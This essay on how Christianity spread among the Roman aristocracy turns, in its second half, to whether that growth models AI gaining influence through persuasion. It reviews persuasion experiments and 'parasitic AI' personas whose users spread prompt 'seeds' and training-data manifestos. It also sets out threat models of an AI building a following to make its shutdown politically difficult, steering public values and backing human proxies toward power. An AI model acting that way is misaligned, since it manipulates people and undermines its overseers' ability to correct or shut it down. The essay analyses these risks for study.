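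In 1961 Brown shifted attention from politics to the family, and many later historians thought that Christian wives gradually converted pagan families. Salzman found little support for this. Marriages between pagans and Christians were rare in her sample, and women did not convert earlier than men. Of the 99 women on her list, 84 were lifelong Christians, but she attributes this to the survival of Christian letters and epitaphs. Families seem mostly to have passed on the religion they already had. In 78 of her 87 parent-child pairs, the child kept the parent's religion.

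Families could still produce a Christian majority, because pagans' children changed religion more often than Christians' children did. Five of the 23 children of pagan fathers changed religion (22 per cent), compared with two of the 34 children of Christian fathers (6 per cent). If a fifth of aristocratic families were Christian in one generation and these rates held, the Christian share would be 36 per cent in the next generation, 48 per cent in the one after and 56 per cent in the third. At thirty years to a generation, an aristocracy that was one-fifth Christian in 320 would become mostly Christian in the later 380s. The sample is tiny, and the calculation doesn't explain why pagans' children changed religion more often, but it shows that a majority could build up without many adults converting.

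Third, Christianity became easier for aristocrats to accept. Augustine told his congregation that gold and silver were good if people did good with them, and he described the poor as porters who carried a rich man's treasure to heaven. The epitaph of Petronius Probus, one of the richest men of his time, presents heaven as his next promotion, where he exchanges the emperor's friendship for Christ's and gets new white robes. Praetextatus reportedly joked that he would become a Christian at once if he were made bishop of Rome.

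Most of this evidence dates from the 380s or later, when Christians already held most of the top posts under Gratian. The bishops were probably adapting to rich people who had already joined the church, though their sermons would have made it easier for the rest to follow. The same is true of the career of Paulinus of Nola, a former governor who gave up politics for an ascetic life and became a bishop. He gained more prestige than he had as a senator, and his family kept its estates.

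### How much of the change was due to force?

The timing of Christianity's growth limits how much of it force can explain up to 400. On the logistic curve, Christians were about 70 per cent of the population by 390, before the general bans. Ehrman's lower totals imply about 43 per cent in 390 and 50 per cent in 400. Even if the bans caused all the growth of that decade, they would account for only about one in seven of the Christians alive in 400. Force can explain even less in Egypt, where Depauw and Clarysse put the Christian majority around 350. The earlier bans may have frightened some people into church, but not very many, because emperors were still filling pagan priesthoods. Hopkins places the second great phase of growth after the church's alliance with the state, and for most of that phase the state relied more on money and privileges than on punishment.

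The estimate looks quite different for 550. If Ehrman is right, half the empire was not yet Christian in 400, and the descendants of that half converted under emperors who had outlawed the old worship. Few of them were ever confronted by soldiers or fined. But in 450, a family that wanted to pass on the old religion could not lawfully take its children to a sacrifice. Delmaire thinks the laws of 391 and 392 reduced the old religion to private prayer. Landlords, neighbours and Christian schooling of the young could then bring about the remaining conversions without much open violence. MacMullen and his critics are therefore partly describing different centuries, and his case is much stronger for the later one.

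## Is this growth a model for AI influence?

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence think a system could gain power mainly by persuading people, without force. Early Christianity grew for nearly three centuries with no army and no ruler on its side, so it looks like a precedent, but at the end of that time about nine people in ten were still not Christians. Most writers on AI persuasion discuss persuasion in general or modern political movements, and few mention the early church.

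### The argument for gradual influence

An AI with unusual values would not have to take over the world to spread them. People's values change anyway, and a system that talked to millions of people a day could steer the change by publishing essays and videos, or by treating its own values as obvious in conversation. A system certain to gain a thousandth of the total influence would have the same expected influence as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of complete control. The argument works best for changes that require little sacrifice. Arguing in public would also reveal the system's goals, which would give opponents time to respond.

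A related worry dates from about 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Writers on AI risk imagined "persuasion tools", such as chatbots trained to promote an ideology and programs that coach a person through an argument. Movements would use them to recruit outsiders, as missionaries did, and to keep members loyal, as bishops did. These writers expected the tools to improve slowly and thought that even small gains would matter.

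*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* comes closest to describing a religion. It imagines an AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but would risk being shut down if it tried to seize infrastructure. The AI would first build a following large enough to make a shutdown politically difficult. Some followers would revere it, others would see it as a good economic partner, and the most cynical would join because they expected it to win. Christianity had a similar mixture of believers and careerists after 312. The author calls the scenario very uncertain and says it largely depends on one AI being dominant. On that condition, the author gives the present world a score of 2 out of 10.

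*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on human work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. If every firm and ministry replaced people with AI for sensible reasons of its own, humans could lose their influence over all of them, even if no single agent persuaded anyone and no AI sought power. The nearest Roman parallel is the bishops' courts and poor relief, which people could rely on without much Christian belief, but those still needed human staff and donors.

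### Reasons for doubt

One reply is that societies adapt. People grow suspicious of new methods of influence and copy the ones that work, as Julian tried to do with Christian charity. Anyone who gains power quickly also attracts opponents, who can use persuasive AI too. Most of Christianity's rivals never competed in this way.

Perhaps, too, no persuader can do much better than the most successful cult founders. Persuading others has always helped people survive and have children, so evolution may have brought humans closer to the limit of skill in persuasion than in mathematics. Research reported by Bocconi University suggests that language models may be nearing a ceiling on how persuasive a single political message can be.

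But the best performance so far isn't necessarily the best possible, and some founders did far better than any modern cult leader. Astral Codex Ten notes that Muhammad's first converts were his wife, a cousin, a servant and a friend. About twenty years later he ruled most of Arabia. By then he also commanded armies, so we can't tell how far he would have got by persuasion alone.

### A year or 260 years

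On Stark's curve, Christians increased 6,000-fold between 40 and 300, which takes about 12.6 doublings (log₂ 6,000) of about 21 years each. With a shorter doubling time, the same arithmetic gives very different results:

| Doubling time | From 1,000 to 6 million | From 1,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 260 years | 420 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 month | about a year | 20 months |
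| 1 week | 3 months | 5 months |

Nothing in the history of Christianity shows that a movement could double every month, which is about 250 times the church's pace. If followers did the recruiting, each would have to win one convert a month, whereas the average Christian won about one in twenty-five years. The early Unification Church in America did not come close to doubling every month.

An AI would not face several of the limits that slowed the church. It can send messages instantly instead of by ship, and it can speak to people who can't read, in their own language. Hopkins thought the church had only a few dozen fluent writers in the year 100, whereas an AI company can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for. Every copy can also teach the same doctrine, which the bishops never got all the churches to do.

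The doubling calculation may even be the wrong one for an AI. Christian numbers had to compound because new converts came mostly through existing Christians. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a chatbot could try to persuade all of them at once. Its success would depend on how many people trusted it, what they heard from rival influences, and whether the people it persuaded stayed persuaded.

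### What experiments have measured

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. It measured how much a conversation changed people's views, but did not compare the models with skilled human persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how much AI and human persuaders change people's opinions. In the first three studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human, and a typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows the effect of each group of human persuaders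 compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

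The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

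This result partly supports the view that humans are near the limit of persuasiveness. Per word, the AI was no more persuasive than a champion debater, but it can produce far more words, and in a text conversation that was enough to win.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change behaviour. People talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so a change in people's stated attitudes is a poor guide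 to what they will do.

These were paid participants talking to strangers, and nobody argued the other side. An AI campaigner would have to get people's attention first, and might then face another AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have equally good models, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Labelling messages as AI-written looks like a weak defence so far, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't make them less persuasive.

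### From a changed answer to lasting allegiance

A Christian convert's break with the old gods was a much larger commitment than giving 21 pence more to charity, and none of these experiments involved anything close to that break. They do show how long the smaller effects last.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. The AI's effect on the 2,782 people who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had taken part in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what they gave this time.

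Shorter follow-ups give a mixed picture:

- *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month.
- In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat about either Republican views on the environment or cats and dogs. A week later, the first group felt only slightly warmer towards Republicans than the second.
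- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports no fading after two weeks. Average ratings of how immoral certain acts were rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chat and stood at 4.7 at the follow-up. The sample for this result was small (the published statistics imply 26 people). The ratings also started well below those in the control condition, so part of the rise could be a drift back towards the average.

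An AI that talked to the same people every day could renew the effect before it faded, as weekly meetings presumably did for Christians. Researchers have only begun to study this. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 770 Italian adults over four waves. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to discount a persuader they have heard many times.

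How well a movement keeps its members can matter more than how fast it recruits. If it wins a fixed share of outsiders each month and loses a fixed share of members, it levels off at:

share of the population = gain / (gain + loss)

The AI's effect in the long follow-up shrank by an average of about 17 per cent a month. A movement that lost members at that rate and won 1 per cent of outsiders a month would level off at under 6 per cent of the population. If it won people ten times as fast, it would level off at 37 per cent. If it kept the original recruitment rate but lost only 1 per cent of its members a month, it would reach half. These numbers are only an illustration, because the follow-up measured points of agreement rather than membership. But the church had many ways of keeping people, including congregations, charity and the upbringing of children, and none of the experiments tested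 anything like them.

A chatbot could supply some of this itself. Some users now treat one as a close friend or partner, so it could be the friend inside the group that the network theory requires, for millions of people at once. But it would have to organise its human followers to bring these people meals when they are ill or introduce them to a husband.

### Users who spread an AI's ideas

There is some evidence that followers do organise. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* examined hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot, mostly ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The pattern was almost absent before January 2025 and became common that April. The chatbot personas talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and users began posting manifestos and founding online forums on their behalf. Some of this material made up a loose quasi-religion called Spiralism.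 Users also shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* tested a few on a later model, and about half worked. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that such projects followed in about 30 per cent of cases.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes an explanation. People excited about ideas they have worked out with a chatbot often feel driven to write about them. Others who are similarly excited recognise the ideas and pass them on, and the most widely shared texts may end up in the training data of later models. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that many of the manifestos were written to get into training data.

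These observations cover only people who posted in public, so the 30 per cent is probably too high for users in general. Nobody has counted how many readers of a manifesto became followers, so a growth rate can't be calculated. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* also leaves open how much doctrine the personas shared. Unlike a congregation, such a group depends on a company that can change or withdraw its model, although some users try to move their persona to another model.

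Even rare effects could involve many people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that agrees too readily can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. On Stark's curve, the number of Christians reached a million in about 245. But a million people with separate delusions have no shared belief or leader, and most have never heard of each other.

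### Rulers, proxies and force

An AI might not need a mass following. It could help ambitious people win power, using no more skill than the most skilled political leaders of the past. It could back several people at once and put more effort behind whoever made progress, so it would depend less on luck. Sceptics reply that past leaders depended on wars and crises that nobody could plan, and that even dictators needed other people's support. Both points are fair, but an AI could wait for a crisis, and several dictators had enough power to reorganise a whole economy.

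Constantine's career supports this argument better than the growth of the congregations does, because his favour brought the churches money and legal privileges that nearly three centuries of recruiting had not. Someone trying to copy the church's rise would learn more from how bishops gained his trust than from how ordinary Christians recruited their neighbours.

Constantine was a poor proxy for the bishops, since he exiled Arius to please them and then let him return. A patron that powerful could just as easily have used an AI for his own purposes. A later emperor could also withdraw imperial support, as Julian did.

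Christianity completed its rise partly by force, as later emperors banned sacrifice and finally made baptism compulsory. Its growth therefore does not show that persuasion alone can win over a whole society. It shows what persuasion achieved without force only in the years before Constantine, when the church won perhaps a tenth of the population.
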